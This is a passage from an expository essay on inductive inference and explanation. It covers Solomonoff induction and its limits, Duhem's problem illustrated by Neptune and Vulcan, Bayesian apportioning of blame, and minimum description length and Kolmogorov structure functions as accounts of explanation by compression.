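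Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give a limit on the agent's total error when it predicts a computable sequence. Its error in each round is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right symbol. If the sequence has a description of k bits that marks its own end, the errors add up to at most 0.693 × k plus a constant, or about 693,000 for a million bits. In the example with 10% misses, the error is 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth, so the errors add up to about 384,000 by the crossover.

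If the data come from one of the hypotheses on the list, then with probability 1 the agent's forecasts converge to the forecasts of that hypothesis. Sterkenburg derives this from a 1962 theorem by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires the agent to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true hypothesis. The agent does so because the true hypothesis has a positive starting weight.

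The theorem's conclusion holds with probability 1, so it can still fail on sequences that have probability 0, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent becomes certain of its next input. If a sensor flips a tenth of its readings at random, the agent's forecasts converge to 0.9 and 0.1. And because the theorem concerns only forecasts, it doesn't imply that the agent's weight concentrates on the true hypothesis when others predict equally well.

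For Solomonoff induction, the condition means that a computable process generates the data, possibly with random elements. Sterkenburg considers this a real assumption about the world that is hard to assess. If it is false, the convergence theorem no longer applies, but the limit on regret still holds, so the agent still predicts about as well as any program a computer could run.

### Rules that cover only part of the data

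Sometimes part of a sequence follows a simple rule while the rest follows no computable rule. Suppose a sensor sends every reading twice. The first copy may be unpredictable, but anyone who notices the repetition can predict the second perfectly. A good predictor ought to learn the repetition even if no program on its list describes the first copies.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) shows that for some sequences, the probability that Solomonoff's original formula gives to the second copy of a bit doesn't converge to 1. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the first copies. At infinitely many of the second copies, the predictor then gives the right bit a probability well short of 1, although the second copy has always matched the first.

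The original formula leaves some probability unassigned, for programs that stop printing. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem, and the agent then learns every computable rule of this kind, according to *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. But it may learn slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules the errors at the predictable positions add up to infinity. The squares of the errors have a finite sum, but their upper bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

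Kusum obtains a better limit for a different predictor, which has access to a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Unlike the Solomonoff predictor, this predictor lists every hypothesis that a program could compute from the predictor's own forecasts.

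The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The predictor's excess loss over this hypothesis therefore occurs only where the rule applies, and it is at most the length of the rule in bits plus a constant.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range, for example that the sensor errs between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on conditions nobody can compute. The predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the range. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 35,000, apart from the constant. Such an agent can therefore learn how reliable its sensor is without a full model of the faults.

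### The choice of universal computer

A difference of a million bits in length is meaningful only relative to a particular universal computer. Another computer might have a built-in instruction for most of the true model, making the model only 100 bits longer than the noise hypothesis. The model would then catch up with the noise hypothesis after 213 inputs. On a third computer, the difference might be a billion bits.

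One participant in the AIXI discussion complained that the choice of language could make one hypothesis 2^1,000 times as probable as another. A second replied that the agent would overcome such a factor very quickly. At 0.469 bits per input, this would take about 2,130 inputs. The reply is good for a difference of 1,000 bits, but the difference could be larger.

For any two computers, the limits on regret differ by a fixed number of bits, and both agents' forecasts converge if the data come from a computable process. On other data they may disagree forever, and Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which this happens.

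He also doubts that these results support Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The proof of the regret limit requires only that each hypothesis have a positive starting weight, so it still works if some long programs start with more weight than short ones. In the dispute about noise, the preference for short programs determines which hypotheses are delayed and for how long, but the delay is guaranteed to end because every hypothesis included has some starting weight.

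### Putnam's argument

An agent that someone could build faces a stricter limit, because Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. He used this proof in 1963 to criticise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction.

For example, suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule to predict zeros and ones, counting 1s instead of misses. An adversary computes each forecast and chooses the less probable symbol, or 0 if they are tied. The agent first gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the adversary chooses 0. The probability of a 1 falls to 1/3, so the adversary chooses 1. The probability then returns to 1/2, and the adversary chooses 0 again. The resulting sequence is 010101 and so on.

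Almost any child could continue this sequence, but the agent loses at least one bit on every input. A programmer could add the alternating pattern to the agent's list, but the new agent would also be computable, so the adversary could use its forecasts to generate another sequence that the new agent never learns. Each such sequence has a program only slightly longer than the agent's own, because the adversary's method is so simple.

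A computable agent may therefore treat such a stream as noise forever, even though the stream follows an exact rule. The limit on regret still holds, because it applies only to hypotheses on the agent's list, and the program that generates this stream can't be on that list.

Solomonoff's method is meant to avoid Putnam's argument by including hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below. This larger class contains a mixture that covers all its members. But a forecast is a ratio of two probabilities, and Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to show that a computer can't approximate the mixture's forecasts from below.

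In this variant, the adversary supplies 1s while improving its approximations of the agent's forecasts, until the approximate probability of another 1 exceeds 0.5. It then supplies a 0 and starts again. If a computer could approximate the forecasts from below, this sequence would be computable, and the agent would mispredict it infinitely often. But the agent learns every computable sequence, so no computer can approximate its forecasts this way. According to Kusum, the same difficulty arises if the agent has any deterministic oracle, however powerful.

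### Approximate agents

Sterkenburg objects to the claim that a real agent could approximate Solomonoff induction closely enough, because any computable method counts as an approximation given a suitable choice of universal computer and limits on its resources. Two approximations also need not converge on the same forecasts, even if a computable process generates the data.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the prediction error of an approximation to the Solomonoff mixture. They measure the approximation's quality by its excess log loss over the exact mixture, averaged over sequences drawn from the exact mixture. The exact mixture's expected total squared error is at most proportional to the length of the true hypothesis. The bound for an approximation adds a term proportional to the excess loss times 2 to the power of that length.

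The proof that this term is unavoidable uses a predictor that copies the exact mixture except after one particular opening. Suppose the mixture gives this opening a probability of one in a million, and the predictor then gives both symbols a probability of 0.5 for the next thousand inputs. Because the opening is so rare, this change adds at most 0.001 bits to the average loss. But if the true source always produces the opening, the predictor makes a thousand useless forecasts in a row. If the opening had a probability of one in a trillion, the predictor could make a billion such forecasts with the same limit on the added loss.

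When Li and Teng average over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of the excess loss. They suggest this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare environments. Their worst case uses a predictor constructed to fail, and a trained system need not fail this way, though a low average loss can't rule it out. If the true model is a million bits longer than its rival, even a very good approximation may keep favoring the explanation that the sensor is at fault long after the exact mixture would have dropped it.

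## Should a theory be dropped when one of its predictions fails?

An agent that blames its sensor for a bad forecast keeps its rule and gives up an assumption about the sensor. Scientists can often choose between a theory and an assumption in the same way, because a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, but also a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and optics to correct for the telescope and the air. Philosophers call these extra premises auxiliary assumptions. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one premise is false, but Newton's laws may still be true.

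### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906) that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. His examples include the old theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many took this as proof that light is a wave, but the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and the error could have been in any of those instead. Duhem thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

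He also denied that refuting one theory proves its rival, since physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possible hypothesis. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel.

Physicists do give up theories. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years by adding corrections, but he stopped after Foucault's experiment, although logic didn't force him to. Duhem attributed such decisions to "good sense", but admitted that it is vague and that both sides in a dispute usually claim it. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate the purely logical problem from the one scientists face every day. Scientists usually know something that makes one assumption more suspect than the others.

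### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute (about a thirtieth of the width of the full moon) away from the path astronomers had computed. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravity might fail so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

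Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicted. The point of the orbit closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century. The observed figure was about 43 arcseconds higher. The difference would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree, but it was too large to be a measurement error. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies orbited the sun inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing a planet there, which was named Vulcan before anyone had confirmed the sighting. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, implies the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet.

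Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury. Gershman (2019) cites the discovery of Neptune as evidence that assumptions added to save a theory can lead to discoveries, although psychologists often regard this kind of resistance to evidence as a flaw in human reasoning. After Neptune was found in 1846, an unseen planet was also the obvious explanation to try for Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier was wrong about Mercury, but nobody found the right explanation until 56 years after he proposed the planet.

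### The Bayesian division of blame

The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed in 1979 that probability theory can settle much of what Duhem left to good sense. Suppose a scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption 0.6, and considers them independent. Together they rule out an observation that the scientist then makes, and that observation was equally likely under each of the other three combinations of the theory and the assumption being true or false.

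| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Theory false, auxiliary false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The failed prediction rules out the first combination. The other three keep their relative probabilities, so the scientist divides each by their sum, 0.46. The theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and the auxiliary's falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.13.

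Michael Strevens, another philosopher, gave a general formula for this kind of case in 2001. For an independent theory and auxiliary it comes to

new probability of theory = old probability of theory × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × old probability of theory)

where p is the auxiliary's old probability. The more certain the auxiliary was, the more the theory suffers. With the auxiliary at 0.99 instead of 0.6, the theory would fall from 0.9 to 0.08.

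But the assumption that the observation was equally likely in the other three cases matters a great deal. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the blame depends mainly on how well the theory's rivals account for the observation. He discusses a nineteenth-century puzzle about the moon, whose motion seemed to be speeding up over the centuries. Laplace appeared to have explained this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. The auxiliary assumption was that neither tidal friction nor anything else changed the earth's rotation enough to matter.

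Most rivals to Newton's theory couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling guesses that, if the auxiliary was true, theories that could explain it had only 2% of the probability that Newton was wrong. With the same starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of Newton's theory then falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls to 0.003. Tidal friction does slow the earth's rotation, so it was correct to blame the auxiliary. Even if the auxiliary starts at 0.99, Newton's theory falls only to 0.75, rather than 0.08.

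When a prediction fails, the less probable assumption doesn't always lose more probability. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary with 0.9, then with Dorling's 2% the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary falls to 0.07. Without the 2%, the theory would fall to 0.13 and the auxiliary only to 0.78.

A failed prediction can even count in a theory's favour. Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and their result was wrong by a factor of two. According to Dorling, physicists still took it as strong evidence for the currents, because an effect of roughly that size would have been very surprising without them. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

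Scientists may also know how an instrument is likely to fail. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers at Sobral in Brazil used two telescopes to measure whether the sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. Results from one telescope supported Einstein's theory, while those from the other supported Newton's. The astronomers rejected the second result because heat could have distorted that telescope's mirror, which would have shifted the images in the direction they saw. Nobody could think of a similar fault that would have moved the other telescope's images from the positions Newton's theory predicted to those Einstein's predicted.

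Critics can reasonably ask where the numbers come from. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, reports that the philosopher Deborah Mayo called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". Dorling admits he is guessing how scientists of the time would have bet, but says his conclusions hold under fairly large changes to the guesses. That is true of the starting probabilities in the moon case. The 2% is harder to defend, since it includes theories nobody had thought of. An astronomer in 1860 could have used a similar figure for Mercury and wrongly concluded that Newton's theory was almost certainly safe.

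Testing the auxiliary assumption separately does improve the calculation. Suppose an astronomer favours a hidden planet, Vulcan, over a failure of Newton's law by 9 to 1, and each search would have a 50% chance of finding the planet if it existed. Each failed search halves the odds, so after four the planet's probability falls to 0.36. But this assumes there are only two options. Astronomers could also give up Vulcan and keep Newton's law by blaming a ring of dust or a slightly flattened sun.

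### Progressive and degenerating programmes

If scientists can always save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, it might help to look at a series of such changes rather than one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos took this approach to explain why it can be rational to keep a theory after a prediction fails. In Hartmann's summary of his account, scientists work within a research programme, a sequence of theories with a "hard core" that they leave alone and a "protective belt" that they may change. For astronomers, Newton's laws were the core and the list of planets was part of the belt.

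Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only patch up failures that have already happened. Neptune is a good example of progress, because the change that fixed the orbit of Uranus also predicted where astronomers would find a new planet. Vulcan was a bold and testable proposal in 1859, so Lakatos's standard doesn't count against making it. The programme started to degenerate later, when the searches failed and astronomers kept looking for something else to put near the sun.

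Bayes' rule gives one reason to value new predictions. If an unknown planet was equally likely to be anywhere along the 360 degrees of the zodiac, the chance of finding it within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position was 1 in 180. Galle's discovery could therefore multiply the odds in favour of Le Verrier's calculation over that hypothesis by up to 180. A patch that only fits old data on Uranus gets no comparable support from a later discovery.

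Lakatos's distinction is more useful for judging past programmes than for deciding when to abandon a current one, because a degenerating programme may recover and he set no deadline for it to do so. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, points out that he also conceded that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively". The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, both students of Lakatos, claimed that Bayes' theorem answers the questions he left open. The theorem gives a definite answer once someone supplies the probabilities, but for Mercury in 1860 the important probability was that of a theory nobody had yet invented.

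### No refutation without a rival

In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) argues that a failed prediction only makes a theory "problematic". He defines a theory as refuted if it is not a good explanation and a rival is a good explanation of the same things, or of more. Even then, the refutation is tentative. By this standard, Mercury's orbit made Newton's theory problematic in the nineteenth century, but the theory was not refuted until general relativity explained the orbit in the twentieth.

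Deutsch accepts Duhem's point about logic but doesn't think it should stop science from progressing. There are always countless assumptions one could reject, but few good explanations. When physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, no one came up with a good explanation that used new laws of physics. The only good explanation was a badly attached optical cable. Scientists can't simply blame a failed instrument, because Deutsch requires that claim to be a good explanation too. He considers an explanation bad if it is easy to vary, seems not to account for the facts, or conflicts with other good explanations.

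He also argues that a theory can be refuted without ever making a false prediction. Suppose one theory allows ten possible results of an experiment and doesn't explain why any of them should occur, while its rival predicts the first. If the first result keeps occurring, the permissive theory makes no false prediction, but only its rival explains the pattern. An agent scored by log loss would also come to favour the rival if the permissive theory spreads its probability over all ten results.

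One objection is that a theory can fail so often that people should stop relying on it even if they have nothing better. Deutsch can agree that such a theory is in serious trouble. He only denies that people can learn from the failures what to believe instead, since "gravity is not due to curvature" explains nothing by itself. Like Duhem's good sense, his criteria leave room for disagreement about which explanations are good. Deutsch accepts this and expects scientists who disagree to pursue different lines of research.

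### A predictor with whole bundles

The agent in the forecasting game can make its next forecast without solving Duhem's problem. A hypothesis has to combine a law of gravity with a list of planets and an error rate for the telescope to give planetary observations a probability. The agent reweights each combination as a whole as inputs arrive. Anyone who wants to know how well Newton's law is supported can add up the weights of all the combinations that contain it, which is how the theory's 0.78 in the worked case was calculated.

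Such an agent also needs a rival bundle before it gives one up, and to this extent it behaves as Deutsch recommends. The weights are shares of a total, so a lone bundle keeps a share of 1 however badly it predicts, as long as it never assigns probability 0 to what happens.

But the agent doesn't require the rival to be a good explanation. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This accounts for Mercury's orbit, but only because Hall chose the number to fit it, and the law later proved incompatible with the moon's motion. An agent that saw only data about Mercury might well have preferred Hall's law to Newton's and would have had no reason to drop it until other observations counted against it.

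The shares also don't show how badly the whole list is doing. Suppose every bundle gives its forecasts a probability of 0.9, but even the best bundle's forecasts come true only 70% of the time. That bundle loses 1.10 bits per input instead of the expected 0.47, and may still have the largest share. An agent could notice the difference and treat it as a sign that something is missing from its list, much as astronomers treated the errors for Uranus, but it wouldn't learn from this what to add.

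Le Verrier and Adams had to think of another planet before they could work out its position. Hartmann notes that standard Bayesian reasoning has no prior for a theory that nobody has proposed. One can reserve some probability for "none of the above", but this yields no forecasts until someone says what the alternative is. Walker writes in *Against Bayesianism* that the statistician Leonard Savage thought Bayesian decision theory was sensible only in "small worlds", where people can consider the possibilities before they act.

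Solomonoff induction avoids the difficulty because its list already contained the needed bundles before anyone observed Uranus. One had an eighth planet, and another had the equations of general relativity, at least to any accuracy a computer can manage. But Solomonoff induction is incomputable, so a real agent needs a way to come up with new bundles.

Some of this could be automated. Once someone has the idea of an extra planet, its mass and orbit can be calculated, so a program that tried adding bodies to the solar system could have located Neptune. The same program would have proposed a planet like Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit. When the searches failed, it could have tried smaller bodies or more of them, but it would never have reached general relativity, because it could only add bodies and general relativity required a different law of gravity.

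## Is compressing the data the same as explaining them?

Positing Neptune and adopting Hall's exponent each made Newton's theory fit an orbit it had not fit before. One way to compare such repairs is to count the bits needed to state each one and the bits it saves in describing the observations. A repair that takes more bits to state than it saves has only moved the data into the theory. Statisticians have developed this idea into a general method for choosing hypotheses, and at least one philosopher thinks that understanding consists in compression.

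### Forecasts and codes

Compressing data means encoding them in fewer symbols so that a receiver can recover them exactly. Any forecaster can do this with arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next. The sender then divides that part using the next forecast, and repeats this for each symbol.

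The agent in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three symbols that arrived. The first symbol might shrink the interval to 0–0.9, the second to 0–0.45 and the third to 0.405–0.45. The final interval has a width of 0.045, the product of the three probabilities. The sender needs a binary fraction that stays inside this interval whatever digits follow it. The digits 01101 work because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.40625 and 0.4375. The message therefore takes 5 bits, and the agent's total log loss was 4.5.

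The receiver runs the same forecaster. The forecaster needs no data for its first forecast, so the receiver can find which part of the first division contains the fraction and read off the first symbol. The forecaster then uses that symbol to make its second forecast, which lets the receiver read off the second symbol in the same way.

According to *Lossless Compression* (2025), the code for a whole sequence is typically less than 2 bits longer than its log loss, however long the sequence is. One can also turn codes into probabilities. If no sequence's code is the beginning of another's, one can give each sequence a probability of 2^(-length of its code), so that shorter codes mean higher probabilities, and these probabilities never add up to more than 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that compressing well and modelling well by log loss are the same thing, so anyone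 who trains a language model on log loss is also training a compressor.

But the receiver needs a copy of the forecaster. If both sides had it before the data arrived, it adds no bits to the message. If the sender built it after looking at the data, the message length must include the bits that describe it. For example, a lookup table that contains all the data gives every symbol a probability of 1, so its log loss is zero. But the sender must first transmit the table, which is as long as the data.

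### Two-part codes

A two-part code includes this cost. The first part states a hypothesis, and the second encodes the data with that hypothesis's forecasts:

total length = bits to state the hypothesis + log loss of the data under it

The sender chooses the hypothesis that makes the total message shortest. Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed this in 1968 as the principle of minimum message length (MML), and Jorma Rissanen proposed a similar principle, minimum description length (MDL), in 1978. Wallace was a Bayesian and let a prior determine the length of the first part. Rissanen wanted codes that work well without requiring anyone to believe a prior. Wallace called the two-part message an "explanation" of the data.

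Stating a hypothesis can take few bits. In an example from Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the sender has nine codes to choose from, and naming one takes about 3.2 bits. With an infinite list, naming the code at position k can take about 2 × log2(k) + 1 bits, or 21 bits for the thousandth. This number stays the same as the data grow, while the number of bits the code saves usually increases.

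Numerical parameters are harder, because the sender has to decide how many digits to state. More digits improve the fit but lengthen the first part. For one parameter and n observations, a good compromise takes about half of log2(n) bits, which is also the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular shortcut for choosing models. For a neural network with millions of parameters there is no obvious compromise, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the chosen precision affects the trade-off.

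### A pattern with fifty exceptions

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits repeats the pattern 0110, except at 50 places where the bit is flipped. A literal copy takes 1,000 bits. A sender could instead state the pattern and list the exceptions.

Suppose the pattern and the instruction to repeat it take 30 bits. Stating the number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000, takes another 10. Listing the 50 places one by one would take about 10 bits each, or 500 in all, but some of those bits would be wasted on the order of the places, which doesn't matter. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 places out of 1,000. If the sender and receiver agree in advance on a number for each way, the sender can transmit the right number in 282 bits. The whole message then takes 322 bits instead of 1,000.

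The pattern is the candidate explanation, and the exceptions are what it leaves unexplained. If the exceptions fell on every twentieth bit, another rule of perhaps 20 bits could replace the 292 bits that state their number and positions, and nothing would be left unexplained. If they fell at random, no such rule would shorten the description.

Even a poor pattern can save bits. With these costs, using 0110 still takes fewer bits than the literal copy when there are 390 exceptions, which means the pattern is right only 61% of the time.

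A saving of 678 bits is almost certainly not luck. There are so few short messages that a code can shorten at most one string in 2^678 by that much, so a fair coin would practically never produce such a string. This argument requires the sender to choose the code before seeing the data, since anyone can later design a code that encodes a particular string in one bit. It also shows only that the data aren't coin tosses, not that the process producing them works by repeating 0110.

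### Kolmogorov's structure function

The length of the shortest description of the data, called their Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't show how much of that description is pattern and how much is residue. A random string has a very high Kolmogorov complexity but contains no pattern. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) notes that this distinction was important to Kolmogorov. At a conference in Tallinn in 1973, he proposed a way to draw it.

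In his proposal, a model of a string x is a finite set of strings that includes x. The smaller the set, the more the model rules out. The structure function gives the best that a model can do with a limited description:

h(a) = the smallest log2(size of S), over all sets S that contain x and have a description of at most a bits

The logarithm of the set's size is the number of bits it takes to pick out x once the receiver knows the set. For the string with 50 exceptions, if they fall at random, some of the possible models are:

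| Set that contains the string | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | a few | 1,000 | just over 1,000 |
| All strings that differ from the pattern at exactly 50 places | 40 | 282 | 322 |
| The same set, cut in half 141 times | 181 | 141 | 322 |
| This string alone | 322 | 0 | 322 |

The function falls from about 1,000 to 282 once the description can use 40 bits. After that, each bit added to the description only halves the set, so the total stays the same. The last three models all have the shortest possible total. Statisticians call such a model sufficient, because it captures all the regularity in the data. The last row amounts to a compressed lookup table, so the total alone can't distinguish the pattern from such a table. Kolmogorov's theory distinguishes them by using the sufficient model with the shortest description,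 called the minimal sufficient statistic. Here it is the 40-bit model, which contains the pattern and the number of exceptions but not their positions.

In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the two parts meaningful and accidental information. In a record of the positions of heavenly bodies, the laws of gravity would be meaningful and the particular settings of the observations accidental. They prove that, at every limit on model complexity, the shortest two-part code selects a model for which the data are as typical as possible. They call such models the "best explanations" among those considered.

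In this sense the best explanation need not be true. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine that someone tosses a fair coin 100,000 times and gets 0 every time. A method that named a fair coin as the source would be right, but they consider it a bad method because such data are very untypical of a fair coin. They conclude that the task is to model the data as well as possible rather than to find their true cause. That is sensible advice for someone who has only the data, but people usually want an explanation to give the true cause as well.

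Letting any describable set count as a model also creates a difficulty. Suppose a 10,000-bit string repeats a random-looking pattern of 200 bits, with a few exceptions. One model specifies the pattern, while another specifies only that some 200-bit pattern repeats and leaves the pattern to the second part of the code. The vaguer model is about 200 bits shorter, but the second part of its code is about 200 bits longer, so the totals are equal. The vaguer model is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic, and the pattern counts as accidental.

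Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves a general result of this kind. If a string shares little information with the halting sequence, an incomputable list of which programs eventually stop, then a very short model of the string already leaves nothing but noise. Strings from any process that a computer could simulate, even with random inputs, almost always meet this condition. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models, which is what statisticians use when they apply MDL in practice. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what can count as an explanation.

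### The shortest code names no hypothesis

A mixture of hypotheses, such as Solomonoff's, compresses the data at least as well as the best two-part code, apart from small constants. This is because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum over all hypotheses, while a two-part code with the same weights uses only the largest term. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a short proof, and *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) adds, following Grünwald, that the mixture's code is often strictly shorter.

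The number of extra bits needed to name the best hypothesis is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability given the data, so the more clearly the data single it out, the fewer bits naming it adds. If its probability is 0.99, naming it adds 0.014 bits. If a thousand hypotheses are equally probable, naming one adds about 10 bits. A two-part code wastes these bits because it has a separate message for every hypothesis that could encode the same data, and a receiver who only wants the data needs just one of those messages.

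The agent in the forecasting game doesn't have to use any bits to name a hypothesis. It can encode each symbol with its current forecast, and a receiver can compute the same forecast from the earlier symbols. This is called a prequential code, and it never includes a model's parameters. MDL researchers now generally prefer codes that don't name a hypothesis, and Grünwald calls the version with two-part codes "crude" MDL. Anyone who wants a hypothesis can still pick the most probable one from the mixture, which is the one the two-part code would have named. But this extra step doesn't make the code any shorter, so an agent that aims only at compression has no reason to take it.

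### Understanding as compression

Kitcher's idea of unification suggests that a good explanation might be a kind of compression, even though the best compressor need not state an explanation. Newton's law of gravitation takes the same number of bits to state whether it is used to encode only the path of Mars or the paths of all the planets, the tides and a falling stone. Each new use therefore saves more bits.

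Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, thinks that understanding consists in compression, rather than merely being accompanied by it. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He tells of a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician remembers a few principles and the general strategy and can work out the rest.

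This account can explain why people who know the same facts may understand them to different degrees. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can also work out what might have delayed this one and how he felt about it.

Compressing something doesn't always help people understand it. A rule that shortens a run of similar symbols in a proof would save space in a computer file, but it wouldn't make the proof any easier to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that his account concerns descriptions that people can actually use to reconstruct what they need. He gives the same reply to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who objected that one can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, and that the resulting system is more unified than the usual one but harder to understand. The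 reply is reasonable, but it means that how much someone understands depends on their ability to use the description as well as on the number of bits.

Wilkenfeld also accepts an awkward result about overfitting. His example is a set of 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial may describe them in fewer bits than the quadratic plus a list of its 22 errors. If so, he concedes, someone who wanted to understand only these points would understand them better with the polynomial. He prefers the quadratic because it generates more accurate information about future data, so the compression that matters must cover more than the data at hand.

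### What a short code leaves out

The flagpole is a harder case for the view that explaining is compressing. Suppose someone wants to transmit the heights of a thousand poles and the lengths of their shadows. Using the sun's position and the law that light travels in straight lines, the receiver can calculate the shadows from the heights or the heights from the shadows, so the sender can transmit either set equally well. Kolmogorov complexity is symmetric in this way in general: describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, if each step starts from a shortest description and we ignore small terms. Code length is therefore no reason to say that the pole explains the shadow rather than the reverse.

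Wilkenfeld can largely accept this. He is willing to grant that an answer to why an event happened must mention its causes, because he thinks a "why" question is a request for causes. He denies only that all understanding depends on causes, since people also understand mathematical proofs, which involve no causes. But then compression is at most part of an explanation of an event, and something else has to distinguish cause from effect.

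Description length also depends on the language used, just as the length of a program depends on the universal computer it runs on. The choice of language rarely matters for a saving as large as 678 bits, but it can determine which of two serious theories has the shorter code when their codes are of similar length.

An argument by Sterkenburg weakens the attempt to derive Occam's razor from Solomonoff's theory. In his 2018 dissertation *Universal Prediction*, and again in 2026, he argues that the theory's apparent preference for simplicity comes from one way of writing it down. In the usual version, fair coin tosses supply the input to a universal machine, so a short input is more probable than a long one. But a biased coin gives the same class of predictors if the machines are chosen to suit it. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a run of 20 heads has probability 0.12, and a run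 of two tails has probability 0.01. The longer input is now more probable, and the predictors are just as reliable.

A defender of the razor can reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Starting weights can't add up to more than 1, so an agent with infinitely many hypotheses must give all but a few of them very little weight. Sufficiently long hypotheses will therefore start with low weights in any language. This is correct but very weak, because it still allows a prior that favours some million-bit hypothesis over every shorter one.

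Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so the advice to prefer simplicity has no content until someone specifies the language. The choice of language supplies an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Such a bias may suit the world very well, and physicists' preference for simple equations has worked for them. But the support for that preference comes from the history of physics rather than the mathematics of compression.

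### Structure that a limited observer can find

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run and how hard it is to find. A cryptographic generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed are then a very short description of the output. But if the generator is secure, nobody without the seed can feasibly predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Other short programs are easy to write down but too slow to use, such as a simulation of the weather from the laws of particle physics.

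Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define structure relative to an observer with limited computation. They consider only programs that can calculate the probability of the data, and generate samples like them, within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P that minimises

length of P + expected log loss of the data under P

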